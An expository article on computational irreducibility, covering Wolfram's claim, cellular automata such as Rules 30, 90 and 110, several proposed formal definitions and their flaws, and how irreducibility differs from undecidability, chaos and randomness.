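# Computational irreducibility and the limits of predicting complex systems without simulating them

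## What computational irreducibility claims

A process that unfolds in steps is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after n steps with substantially less computation than running the n steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named the property in the 1980s, when he was studying very simple computer programs, and he has argued ever since that it is common in nature too. If he is right, scientists could know the laws and starting conditions of some systems completely and still have to simulate them to work out their future.

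Mathematical physics developed around processes that are not computationally irreducible. For example, a formula can give a planet's position a thousand years from now without computing the positions in between. Wolfram (2002) uses this example in *A New Kind of Science* and describes most of the great successes of theoretical science as ways of reducing the computation needed for a prediction. Such a method is a shortcut, meaning one fixed procedure that gives the state after n steps, for every n, using an amount of computation that grows more slowly than the amount simulation needs. Simulation computes the states in order, each from the one before.

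The formulas fail when several planets pull on one another. Newton remarked in 1684 that finding exact, easily calculated laws for such motions would exceed the power of any human mind. According to Wolfram Science's note *History of computational irreducibility*, scientists mostly blamed such failures on inadequate models, poor data or a lack of cleverness. By 1984, Wolfram had formulated the idea that in many cases no shortcut exists.

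### Two automata, one black cell

Programs called elementary cellular automata led him to this idea. Each runs on an endless row of cells, each black or white. At each step, the same rule updates every cell at once, giving it a new colour that depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) describes Wolfram's convention for numbering them. Black is written as 1 and white as 0, and the rule's outputs for 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000, in that order, form an eight-digit binary number.

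Rule 90 (01011010) makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The new colour is left XOR right, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Rule 30 (00011110) is left XOR (centre OR right). Here are the first rows of both, starting from a single black cell and leaving out the endless white on either side.

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
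| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Every second cell in the Rule 90 pattern is white. If we leave those cells out, we can number the rest of row n from the left, as positions 0 to n. Counting black as 1 and white as 0, each remaining cell is the sum modulo 2 of the two cells diagonally above it. The same addition, without the reduction modulo 2, produces Pascal's triangle, so the cell at position k of row n is black if the binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd and white if it is even. A theorem that Édouard Lucas published in 1878 gives the colour without any addition. It states that C(n, k) is odd exactly when k, written in binary, has no 1 in a place where n has a 0.

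In binary, 10 is 1010 and 2 is 0010. The only 1 in 0010 lines up with a 1 in 1010, so the cell at row 10, position 2 is black, and C(10, 2) is 45, which is odd. Position 3 is 0011, which has a 1 under the final 0 of 1010, so that cell is white, and C(10, 3) is 120, which is even.

Comparing digits saves a lot of work in later rows. One million in binary is 11110100001001000000, which has 20 digits, so 20 comparisons settle the colour of any cell in row 1,000,000. Simulation has to fill in every row on the way. Row t has 2t + 1 cells, so rows 1 to n together have n² + 2n, which for a million rows is about 10^12 cell updates. The digits also give the number of black cells in the row. The number has seven 1s, and k may have either digit under each of them, so 2^7 = 128 of the 1,000,001 positions are black. Wolfram makes the same point with a second automaton, which takes the digits of a cell's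 coordinates as its starting row and produces the cell's colour after 20 steps instead of a million.

Lucas's method also works when Rule 90 starts from several black cells, because the resulting pattern is the XOR of the patterns that each cell would have produced alone. Rule 30 lacks this property. Two adjacent black cells produce 1101 in the next row, whereas the XOR of their separate patterns is 1001. The OR in the rule makes neighbouring cells interfere, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects many rows later.

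Wolfram recalls spending "a huge amount of time" looking for a procedure that would give the colour of a Rule 30 cell directly, and he traces the idea of irreducibility to his failure to find one. Parts of the pattern are regular, since cells outside the growing triangle are white and the left side settles into stripes. No formula is known for the rest, and the Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler project's *Rule 30* notes that nobody can yet prove whether the middle column ever repeats.

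### Counting the cost

"There is no formula" is an imprecise way to state the claim because, as Zwirn points out, whether a formula exists depends on which operations it may use. The number of computational steps is easier to define. The standard way to count them uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step the head reads the symbol under it, and the machine follows the table to write a symbol, move the head one cell left or right, and change its internal state. The running time is the number of steps the machine takes before it halts, as a function of the input.

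Computer scientists compare running times with O-notation. A running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n above n₀. The notation ignores constant factors because they can depend on the machine. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, recall a theorem that for any machine running in time f(n) and any ε > 0, another machine does the same job in εf(n) + n steps. Larger differences can also depend on the machine. Checking whether a string of length l reads the same backwards takes on the order of l² steps on a one-tape machine but only on the order of l on a two-tape machine. Going from any number of tapes down to one at most squares the order of the running time. The difference between 20 operations and 10^12 remains large under any such change of machine, but a claim that something takes at least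 n² steps has to specify the machine.

A table that advances Rule 30 ten rows at a time would not refute computational irreducibility, because a program using it would still need n/10 rounds to reach row n. The table would also need 2^21 entries, about two million, because a cell's colour depends on 21 cells ten rows earlier. Wolfram argues that such a rule is itself more complicated and may save no effort in the end, and that real reducibility has a far more dramatic effect.

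The steps of a cellular automaton can be counted as total work, the number of elementary operations, or as parallel time, the number of rounds needed when many operations happen at once. Computing row 1,000,000 takes about 10^12 operations but only a million rounds if every cell has its own processor. In *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science*, a review of Wolfram's book, Lawrence Gray (2003) draws the same contrast, observing that a Turing machine has one processor and a cellular automaton has infinitely many. A method could reduce total work or parallel time without reducing the other, so a claim of irreducibility is incomplete until it specifies which one it concerns.

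Wolfram usually measures computational effort against the number of digits in n. He notes that the effort is roughly proportional to that number for repetitive and nested patterns, whereas an irreducible process may require following all n steps. Since a number with d binary digits is about 2^d in size, he describes the irreducible case as requiring exponentially more work. The word "exponentially" refers only to how the work grows with the number of digits in n, so it can apply even when the total is an ordinary amount of computing, such as a million steps.

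The claim must also concern one method that works for every n, because a fast program always exists for any single n. The middle cell of Rule 30's row 1,000,000 is either black or white, so either "print 1" or "print 0" gives the right answer immediately, although somebody would have to run the simulation to learn which. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for any fixed piece of data, the fastest program is always something like "print" followed by the data. A program that stores the first billion answers fails at the next row. To rule out stored answers, the claim must require a single program of fixed size that handles every n.

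### Why Wolfram thinks it is common

A system is universal if, given a suitable starting state, it can carry out any computation a computer can. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) argued that finding a shortcut through a physical process requires a computation more sophisticated than the process itself. But computers are physical systems, and he expected universal ones to be as powerful as any physical system can be. He concluded that a physical system that can act as a universal computer has no general shortcut.

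He gave examples, including electric circuits, gases of hard spheres with obstructions, and networks of chemical reactions. He also conceded that the constructions were "arcane", and that hard problems would be rare if they arose only there. His thesis that they are common rested on weaker evidence, namely that scientists study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts for them. He worded his claims with matching caution, calling four of the seven automaton patterns he pictured "probably" irreducible and writing that most chaotic automata "are expected" to be irreducible even if they are not universal.

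In his 2002 book, Wolfram proposed a general law to fill the gap, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It states that almost all "processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". He calls the principle a ["bold hypothesis"](Wolfram Science's *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*).

His argument from the Principle to irreducibility has four premises, which differ considerably in status. One is that any process that follows definite rules counts as a computation, whether its elements are cells, numbers or molecules. This is more a way of describing processes than a discovery about them, and disputing it matters little to the argument.

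Another premise is the conjecture about physics that nothing in nature computes anything more sophisticated than a universal system does. The 1985 paper tied this to conditions such as a finite density of information and a finite speed of transmission. Wolfram thinks a complete theory of physics of the kind he favours would establish it with certainty.

The claim depends mostly on the premise that almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches this limit, and does so from ordinary starting states. This too is a conjecture, and a much stronger one. Its best example is Rule 110, an elementary automaton that Matthew Cook proved universal in the 1990s. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) shows that three trivial rules, alternating from cell to cell, can emulate Rule 110, and that random starting rows come to obey it more than 90% of the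 time. Universality may therefore need only very simple rules. But the premise also requires computation that is hard to predict, and a row that obeys Rule 110 is not necessarily carrying out any.

The remaining premise is that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. Wolfram argues for this by contradiction. If a predictor could find the system's state after n steps in far fewer than n steps, the universal system could emulate the predictor and so compute its own state after n steps before it had run n steps.

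But emulation takes extra steps. If emulating m steps of the predictor takes m² steps, the system outruns itself only when the predictor needs fewer than √n steps to predict n. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a predictor that needs n^0.6 steps, about 4,000 for a million. Zwirn and Delahaye give a rigorous version for universal Turing machines, which can emulate other machines with only a logarithmic slowdown, and there the possible speedup is at most a factor on the order of log² n. For Rule 110, the argument at first allowed a far larger speedup, because Cook's construction ran exponentially slower than the machines it emulated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial in 2006.

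Early reviewers mainly criticized the conjecture that complex-looking systems are universal. Gray found "very little hard evidence" for it and complained that Wolfram leaves "obviously simple" pretty much undefined. Rule 90 looks much like Rule 30 from most starting rows, and Wolfram put both in the same class largely on appearance, yet Rule 90 has an explicit formula. Rule 110, started from one black cell, goes through a complicated sequence of 2,780 rows and then falls into a predictable pattern. So a process can look complex, or follow a universal rule from an ordinary starting state, and still be reducible. Wolfram can fairly answer that the Principle covers only "almost all" processes and that Rule 110's later rows are obviously simple, but this makes the Principle very hard to test, because one learns which behaviour was simple only after finding the shortcut.

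Gray also denied that there is a single highest level of sophistication. Some automata, probably including the two-dimensional Game of Life, can emulate every other automaton on the same grid with only a constant-factor slowdown. He thought it highly unlikely that Rule 110 can do this, though he had no proof. Some automata can keep computing when random errors strike their cells, which most known universal automata cannot do. Irreducibility is a claim about speed, and universal systems are not all equivalent if speed and reliability count.

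The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less hostile to the Principle, which he saw as the conventional wisdom of his field, but more doubtful about what it could establish. Wolfram had searched all of the roughly 4 billion Turing machines with four states and two colours and found that none could speed up certain slow computations. This establishes a lower bound only for machines of that size, though Wolfram conjectured that larger machines would do no better in at least one such case. Aaronson (2002), in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*, doubted that the search could be extended even to five states, because analysing arbitrary machines runs into the halting problem (no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever stops). A shortcut might well need a larger program than the process it shortens, so searching only small programs cannot rule one out.

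### Three readings of the claim

People use "computational irreducibility" for three different claims, and Wolfram's own wording moves between them.

Sometimes computational irreducibility means that a predictor must pass through the same states as the process. Taken literally, this is never true. Rule 135 is Rule 30 with black and white exchanged. Running it from one white cell on a black background and swapping the colours of only the last row gives the correct row of Rule 30 without producing Rule 30's earlier rows, but this is not a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye describe the general case, an algorithm that works through slightly altered versions of the states and corrects the last one, and conclude that requiring the exact path is too restrictive.

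A better reading is that a predictor must do about as much computation as the process itself, whatever method it uses. Wolfram writes that prediction takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". A method whose intermediate results don't resemble the states of the process is therefore not a counterexample if it takes as much computation. He has also suggested, in Wolfram Science's *Amount of computation*, that the amount of computation a process does might be a quantity in its own right, vaguely like entropy.

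Irreducibility doesn't mean that the behaviour has no short description, since a short theory can still be slow to use. Wolfram comes close to claiming that no short description exists when he infers that there can be "no easy theory for almost any behavior that seems to us complex". Yet the whole infinite pattern of Rule 30 can be described in one line, as the rule plus one black cell. Wolfram says this too, and adds that a process is reducible only if a short computation leads from the description to any feature of the behaviour.

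A pattern can also have no short description and still be predictable without simulating every step. Rule 170 copies each cell's colour from its right-hand neighbour, so the whole row moves one place to the left at every step. If coin tosses set the colours of an endless starting row, the pattern has no short description, because the tosses have none. But any cell in row 1,000,000 has the same colour as the starting cell a million places to its right.

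## Attempts at an exact definition

Wolfram's book discusses irreducibility at length but gives no mathematical definition. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to supply one in 2011. They began by classifying elementary cellular automata, each started from one black cell, by how many steps it takes to simulate rows 1 to n in order and how many it takes to compute row n directly from the number n. They count steps on a two-tape Turing machine, which reads one row from the first tape while writing the next row on the second. Row i of a pattern that fills a growing triangle has 2i + 1 cells, so simulation takes on the order of n² steps. A one-tape machine has to keep moving its head back and forth between the two rows, so it takes on the order of n³ steps.

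| Example rules | Pattern | Steps to simulate n rows | Steps to compute row n directly |
|---|---|:-:|:-:|
| 0, 4, 12, 36 | Vanishes or never changes | n | constant |
| 2, 6, 16, 24 | A thin line slopes across the grid | n | n |
| 18, 26, 90, 158 | Growing and regular | n² | n |
| 30, 110 | Growing, with no known formula | n² | unknown |

(The last row of the published table has 90 in place of 30, evidently a slip, since the text discusses Rule 30 there.)

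Rule 158 produces a pattern that can be written down much faster than it can be simulated. If n is odd, row n is a 1, then repetitions of 1100, then 11. If n is even, the row is repetitions of 1110 followed by a 1. Rows 3, 4 and 5, for example, are 1110011, 111011101 and 11100110011. To produce row 1,000,000, a machine can write 1110 half a million times and add a 1. That takes about two million steps, compared with 10^12 for simulation. No method can be much faster, because the machine has to write all 2,000,001 cells in the row.

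### The same path or only the same speed

Zwirn and Delahaye ask whether a machine could compute row n of Rule 30 or Rule 110 in fewer than n² steps, and whether it could do so without computing the earlier rows. A definition could be based on either question.

A definition that requires every method to pass through exactly the same rows is too strict, as the colour-swapped version of Rule 30 shows. The obvious alternative is to call an automaton irreducible if no machine computes row n in fewer than about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye consider this and find it too weak. A machine might spend n² steps on some quite different calculation, and simulation would then be only one of several equally slow routes. They want irreducibility to mean that every route to row n stays close to the route the automaton takes. (They also reject definitions based on the Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth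 of single rows, because a process whose only states are 0 and 1 can be hard to predict although each state is trivial.)

The extra requirement matters less for prediction than for explanation. A forecaster needs to know only whether a faster method exists, and Wolfram's usual wording, which refers to the amount of computation, also concerns only speed. A result about the path would explain why no faster method exists.

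### The definition and its theorem

The definition starts from an enumerating machine, which on input n writes every row up to row n on its tape, in order. Let T(n) be the running time of an efficient enumerating machine, one that no other enumerating machine beats by more than a constant factor.

A machine M is an *approximation* of an enumerating machine if data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁ appear on its tape in that order, and a second machine P, the same for every i, can turn each rᵢ into row i in F(i) steps, where F(n) = o(T(n)/n). This notation means that F(n) divided by T(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. Since T(n)/n is the average time that simulation spends on a row, the conversion must take a vanishing share of that time.

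An automaton is computationally irreducible in this sense if any machine that can compute row n for every n is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that, under this definition, no machine can be faster than simulation by more than a constant factor. Let M be any machine that computes every row of an irreducible automaton. By the definition, M is an approximation. A second machine, M′, runs M but pauses each time some rᵢ appears, runs P to write out row i, and then resumes M. Every row appears in order, so M′ is an enumerating machine and takes at least cT(n) steps for some constant c > 0. The pauses add F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n − 1) steps. For a growing triangle, T(n) is of order n², so F(i) is a vanishing fraction of i and the sum is a vanishing fraction of n². M therefore takes at least cT(n) − o(T(n)) steps, which is more than half of cT(n) once n is large.

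The same proof works for any function f on the natural numbers, with the values f(1), f(2), … in place of rows. The proof is short because the definition already includes most of what the proof needs. To apply the theorem, one would have to show that every possible machine, known or not, leaves near-copies of the earlier rows on its tape.

### A machine that swaps the colours

The definition has difficulty with the machine that computes Rule 30 by running Rule 135 and recolouring only the last row. Zwirn and Delahaye introduced approximations to allow for indirect computations like this one.

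But T(n) is of order n² here, so T(n)/n is of order n, and P has only o(i) steps to restore row i. All 2i + 1 cells of the stored row have the wrong colour. A machine with k tapes can change at most k cells in one step, so the correction takes at least (2i + 1)/k steps. Dividing this bound by i gives a value that stays above 2/k, whereas F(i)/i has to tend to zero. The colour-swapping machine is therefore not an approximation, and Rule 30 fails the definition whether or not it has a shortcut.

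The argument uses almost nothing specific to Rule 30, so it applies to nearly any automaton whose rows grow in proportion to i. It does not apply to a checkerboard, such as the one Rule 50 produces, because exchanging the colours only shifts the pattern, but a checkerboard has an obvious formula and so is reducible anyway. If P has to write row i on a fresh tape instead of correcting the stored row in place, the definition excludes every automaton with growing rows, because copying 2i + 1 cells already takes too long and even ordinary simulation does not count as an approximation of itself. Zwirn and Delahaye had already set aside the automata whose rows barely change, since these are easy to compute directly. Their theorem is correct, but it applies to none of the elementary automata.

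### Zwirn's revision

Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, loosened the definition, and credits a counterexample from Serge Grigorieff for the change. The conversion time F(n) may now be as large as a constant multiple of T\*(n)/n, where T\*(n) is the running time of the fastest machine of any kind that computes the function. (Manuel Blum constructed problems for which every program has a much faster rival, so Zwirn considers only functions that do have a fastest machine, up to a constant factor.)

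P now also receives the numbers n and i. This helps with the factorial function, for example, because a machine that knows n can quickly multiply (n − 1)! by n, but needs many steps to work out n from (n − 1)! alone. The revision also lets the intermediate data vary with n. In 2011 the symbol rᵢ stood both for the machine's final result on input i and for the data it produced on the way to later results. Read literally, the 2011 definition requires a machine whose final results are the true rows to pass through those rows on the way to later results, which is the strict condition that Zwirn and Delahaye wanted to avoid.

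These changes deal with the colour-swapping machine. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, T\*(n) is of order n² and P has time proportional to i, which is enough to recolour 2i + 1 cells. Zwirn gives much the same reason for the new bound, that a smaller one would leave P no time to write a row. If Rule 30 does have a shortcut, P has too little time to write a row, so no machine is an approximation and Rule 30 counts as reducible, as it should. The theorem also still holds, because the pauses add at most a constant multiple of T\*(n) steps and M itself takes at least about T\*(n) steps, so M′ is slower than M by at most a constant factor.

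Zwirn calls a function "strongly" irreducible if every machine must follow the approximate path for every n, and irreducible if this holds for infinitely many n. The weaker definition covers a function that alternates between hard values and the constant 1. Zwirn also calls two functions computationally analogous if each can be converted into the other within the new time bound, and proves that if one is irreducible, so is the other. Rules 30 and 135 would be analogous if neither had a shortcut.

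Changing the order of the work still causes trouble. Instead of finishing each row before it starts the next, a machine can work along diagonals that run down and to the left, starting at the left edge of the triangle. Each cell then depends on the previous cell of its own diagonal and on one cell from each of the two diagonals before it, so the machine can erase older diagonals. For row 3 of Rule 30, the diagonals are 1111, 111, 100, 01, 11, 1 and 1, and their last digits form the row, 1101111. The machine fills in the same 16 cells as simulation does, and both take about n² steps to reach row n.

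But this machine never stores a complete earlier row, since it keeps at most three cells of each. To satisfy the definition, P would have to rebuild row i from the stored diagonals in time proportional to i, and no known method does this for Rule 30. Unless such a method exists, Rule 30 is not irreducible in the revised sense either, even though the diagonal machine saves no work. The difficulty arises because the definition describes the path as a sequence of complete rows. A definition based on individual cell updates would count both orders of updating as the same path.

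### Costs that add up

In *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility*, Gorard (2023) describes irreducibility by how the complexities of successive computations combine. The paper starts with a definition for one fixed input i. A Turing machine's computation of f(i) is reducible if some other machine computes f(i) in fewer steps.

This definition doesn't exclude stored answers. Under it, a machine that just prints a stored copy of f(i) counts as a faster method, so every computation that takes longer than printing its result is reducible.

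Gorard's main idea, which doesn't depend on the fixed input, uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. The objects are complete states of a machine, and an arrow from X to Y is a computation that turns X into Y. An arrow from X to Y and another from Y to Z combine into an arrow from X to Z. Gorard labels each arrow with the least number of steps its computation needs. If getting from X to Y takes at least n steps and getting from Y to Z takes at least m, the combined computation from X to Z is irreducible when it needs at least n + m steps. If it can be done in fewer, the difference measures how reducible it is.

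A functor is a map between categories that preserves the way arrows combine. When the complexities of successive computations add exactly, the map from computations to intervals of time is a functor, and Gorard sums up irreducibility as functoriality. For computations that branch because several rules can apply to the same state, Gorard also asks whether the complexities of parallel branches add, and shows that this is independent of whether the complexities of successive computations add.

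Gorard illustrates the idea with a Turing machine that has two internal states and two colours, run for four steps. Each arrow is labelled with the number of transitions the machine makes. These numbers add, as they would for any machine, because three steps followed by one step make four. They would add even for a simulation of Rule 158, which has a simple formula. To reveal a shortcut, a label would have to give the fewest steps in which any machine could do the same computation, and finding that number is the original problem. The functorial account is therefore more useful as a language for comparing how much computation processes take than as a way of establishing that a process is irreducible.

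### Must a predictor contain a copy?

In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) keep the idea of a common path but drop the question of speed. They are interested in free will. Wolfram had suggested that people seem free because nobody can work out their decisions by a shortcut. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that this explains only why a will *appears* free. Krumm and Müller look for a property that might bear on whether it actually is free.

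Krumm and Müller imagine a cook named John, who decides each morning what to make for breakfast. On some days he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan his apartment and his brain overnight, lock a computer in a safe, and let it calculate his choice. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John is the source of his decision depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his memories and feelings in some form to get the right answer, not on whether it finished before breakfast or long after. If every successful prediction must contain such a copy, the process has what they call *computational sourcehood*.

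Krumm and Müller make this precise by replacing John with a Turing machine T and the computer with a universal machine U, which receives a description of T and reproduces its outputs. They conjecture that for most T, U has to go through T's states step by step. The universal machines in textbooks do this, and a simple function can read T's current state from U's tape at the end of each cycle. Krumm and Müller ask whether every universal machine must work this way.

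The claim cannot hold for every T. For example, if T computes an enormous prime number, discards it, and halts without output, a universal machine can recognise this program and halt at once. Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the claim to a large and varied class of machines. The harder problem of deciding what counts as reading T's state from U remains.

The claim becomes trivial if the read-out function may do too much. For example, a clock that only writes another 1 on its tape at every step has t ones on its tape after t steps. A read-out function that may take time proportional to the length of the tape can use those ones as a counter and run any Turing machine T for t steps itself, so the clock would count as simulating every Turing machine.

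The claim is false if the read-out function is too restricted. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine U that simulates T faithfully but keeps almost all of T's tape encrypted. U decrypts a cell when T needs it, then re-encrypts the cell and erases its working. Computing the key takes exponential time, so no simple function can recover T's state, even though U has computed every step of T. The argument is informal and rests on three stated assumptions, including that nothing else on U's tape helps with the decryption.

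The encrypting machine is also a problem for the 2013 definition. Zwirn requires every machine that computes the rows, however slow, to be an approximation, but P could not decrypt a stored row in the time allowed. Restricting the definition to machines about as fast as simulation would exclude the encrypting machine but not the diagonal machine, which is as fast as simulation.

Krumm and Müller finally propose that the read-out function should preserve structure instead of being simple. If two states of T are close, for example if they differ in one bit, the states of U that represent them should also be close. This excludes the clock, since they show by a counting argument that changing one bit of T's state can require a clock state extremely far away. An encrypted tape can still satisfy the condition, since changing one bit of the original changes only one bit of the encrypted version.

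It is unclear what "close" should mean in general, and Krumm and Müller suspect that counting the differing bits is not the best measure. The published version (Krumm and Müller 2023, in *Free Agency and Determinism*) restricts the conjecture to a large class of machines and most of their inputs, but still does not give it a complete formal definition.

### Comparing the definitions

| Definition | What it requires | What follows | Is any explicit system proved to satisfy it? |
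|---|---|---|---|
| Zwirn and Delahaye | Every machine that computes the states passes near all the earlier ones, with conversion cost o(T(n)/n) | No machine beats simulation by more than a constant factor | No, and automata with growing rows fail it |
| Zwirn | The same, with conversion cost up to a constant multiple of T\*(n)/n | The same, though only for infinitely many n in the weaker grade | No |
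| Gorard | The least costs of successive computations add exactly | Combining two computations saves no steps | Only a four-step example that counts one machine's own transitions |
| Krumm and Müller | Every universal machine that reproduces the process contains a structure-preserving copy of its states | Even slow predictors contain the copy, and no large speed-up is possible | No |

### The candidates

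Zwirn and Delahaye leave open the problem of proving an explicit object irreducible. They list candidates: 2^n in base 10, n!, the nth prime number, the logistic map xₙ = 4xₙ₋₁(1 − xₙ₋₁) with a limited number of digits, Rule 30 and Rule 110. Their own theorem rules out most of these because faster methods exist.

An enumerating machine for 2^n has to write out every smaller power of 2, which takes on the order of n² steps. Repeated squaring skips most of those powers, and with fast multiplication it takes only slightly more than n steps. A machine can compute n! by multiplying the numbers from 1 to n in pairs, then multiplying the products in pairs, and so on, which is also far faster than writing out every smaller factorial. Zwirn himself pointed out in 2013 that 3^(2n) is 3^n × 3^n and that the multiplications in n! can come in any order. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century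 how to count the primes below a given number without listing them, and modern versions of the method find the nth prime in far fewer than n steps.

The logistic map also fails if the limit on digits means rounding every value to a fixed length. The map then has finitely many possible values and must eventually repeat, so the position of n in the cycle gives the answer. When Rule 110 starts from one black cell, as in Zwirn and Delahaye's table, it eventually becomes predictable, so it remains a candidate only for other starting rows. Rule 30 is the only one on the list with no known shortcut even from a single black cell.

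Zwirn proposed two further candidates in 2013, again without proof. One takes a set of binary strings for which a program can always decide membership, and counts how many of the first n strings belong to it. Zwirn thinks that in general the only way to find this number is to test the strings one at a time, but whether that is true depends heavily on the set. If the strings stand for numbers and the set consists of the primes, the count is the number of primes up to a given point, and the faster counting methods apply. The other candidate lists the starting configurations of the Game of Life and counts how many of the first n still have live cells after n steps. No comparable shortcut is known for this count, but Zwirn argues that it is irreducible only on the grounds that running each configuration seems to be the sole way to find out.

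## How it differs from undecidability, chaos and randomness

Zwirn introduces the Game of Life as a candidate for computational irreducibility by citing a known theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every starting configuration, whether it eventually dies out. This theorem is about undecidability. Undecidability, chaos and randomness are all easy to confuse with computational irreducibility. The answer to an undecidable question may lie any number of steps ahead. Chaos magnifies errors in the starting state, and a random string has no short description. Computational irreducibility requires only that a process take a lot of computation to predict. Nobody has proved that an explicit process meets Zwirn's definition, so some examples below assume that a process without a shortcut exists.

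### Questions without a time limit

A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which Alan Turing posed in 1936. The problem is to determine, given a program and its input, whether the program will ever stop.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that D stops, and stops if H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

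Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it will run forever. No algorithm can calculate how long to wait before concluding that a program will never stop, because we could then run each program for that long and solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem extends the result to what programs compute. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. *More Really is Different* (2008) uses the example of squaring a number. For any program p, we can build a program q that first runs p and then, if p stops, squares q's own input. Since q is a squaring program exactly when p stops, an algorithm that could recognise squaring programs would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover questions such as whether a program stops on a given input within 100 steps, which we can answer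 by running it for that long.

### Computers made of cells

The halting problem also applies to universal automata. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure that turns any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row for Rule 110, by way of two simpler kinds of system. A tag system repeatedly deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and uses only the first deleted symbol to determine which symbols to add to the end. A cyclic tag system reads a string of Ys and Ns while cycling through a fixed list of strings, and appends the current string from the list whenever it reads a Y. In Rule 110, gliders, small patterns that travel across a repeating background, represent the Ys, the Ns and the list, and their collisions do the appending.

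The 14 cells 01101001101000 appear in some later row if and only if the Turing machine halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every starting row, whether these cells ever appear would therefore solve the halting problem. The construction needs an infinitely repeating pattern on each side of the central cells, and according to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether Rule 110 is universal from a finite starting pattern.

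The Game of Life runs on an infinite square grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive, and a live cell survives if it has two or three. *Playing Games with Algorithms* recounts that Paul Rendell built an explicit Turing machine out of Life patterns, and that it is undecidable whether a population starting with finitely many live cells ever dies out.

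All these questions become decidable when they are limited to a fixed number of steps. The colour of a Rule 110 cell after n steps depends on only 2n + 1 starting cells, so simulation can always determine it. Rupe and Crutchfield (2023) stress this point about finite-time behaviour in *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, and Wolfram similarly distinguishes a system's ongoing behaviour from its final outcome after perhaps infinitely many steps. Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to answer a question about step n, while undecidability arises when the question sets no limit on the number of steps.

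A question can also be undecidable because it sets no limit on space. Salo and Törmä (2023) prove in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that no algorithm can tell, for every pattern that repeats across the infinite grid, whether some configuration turns into it in a single step.

### One without the other

A process can have a shortcut even if its long-term behavior is undecidable. One example is a counter that goes up by one at every step, attached to a universal machine that moves only when the counter reaches a power of two. After a million steps, the machine has made 20 moves. We can find the state after n steps by simulating only about log₂ n of the machine's moves and setting the counter to n. But whether the machine ever halts is still undecidable.

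This process is universal but extremely slow. So universality alone doesn't imply irreducibility, and the speed at which a system emulates other computers matters. Rule 110 emulates Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown, which makes predicting it P-complete, meaning that the problem is among the hardest solvable in polynomial time.

An irreducible process can also have a completely predictable final state. If we add a timer to a process with no shortcut, and the timer counts down from any chosen number and erases everything at zero, we know how every starting state will end. Finding a state before the erasure still takes as much computation as it did without the timer.

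Finite cellular automata are a less artificial example. An automaton with N cells and two colours has only 2^N possible states, so its fate is always decidable by running it long enough, as Wolfram pointed out in 1985. But 2^N grows very quickly. Deciding whether a Life population dies out in a bounded region is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists expect such problems to take more than polynomial time.

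Universal systems also have starting states whose evolution is easy to predict. Under Rule 110, an all-white row stays white. In Life, a two-by-two block never changes, and a glider made of five live cells moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so after a million generations it has moved 250,000 cells. The undecidability theorem shows only that no single algorithm works for every starting state.

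Wolfram thought a system could be irreducible without being universal, arguing that it may be unable to perform certain computations and still have no shortcut for the ones it does perform. Zwirn's definition of irreducibility supports this view because it applies to one sequence of states, such as the one Rule 30 produces from a single black cell, whereas universality depends on what a system can do from all its possible starting states. A machine that always starts with a blank tape performs only one computation, so it can't be universal, but it is irreducible if that computation has no shortcut.

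### A particle that computes

Moore (1990) showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* that a single moving particle can act as a Turing machine. Moore writes the machine's internal state onto its tape, then reads the cells to the left and right of the head as the digits of two coordinates, so the whole tape becomes one point in a square. Each step of the machine changes a few digits next to the head and moves the head by one place. In the square, this moves a block of points while stretching it in one direction and squeezing it in the other.

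A particle bouncing off a finite number of mirrors can also simulate a Turing machine. Each time the particle passes upward through a horizontal plane, the point where it crosses represents the machine's tape. Parabolic mirrors stretch or squeeze the possible paths and send the particle back through the plane at the point that represents the tape after the machine's next step. The machine halts if and only if the particle enters a particular region, so whether the particle ever enters that region is undecidable, even for someone who knows its starting point exactly. Moore used Rice's theorem to extend this result to almost any question about long-term motion, including whether a path is periodic.

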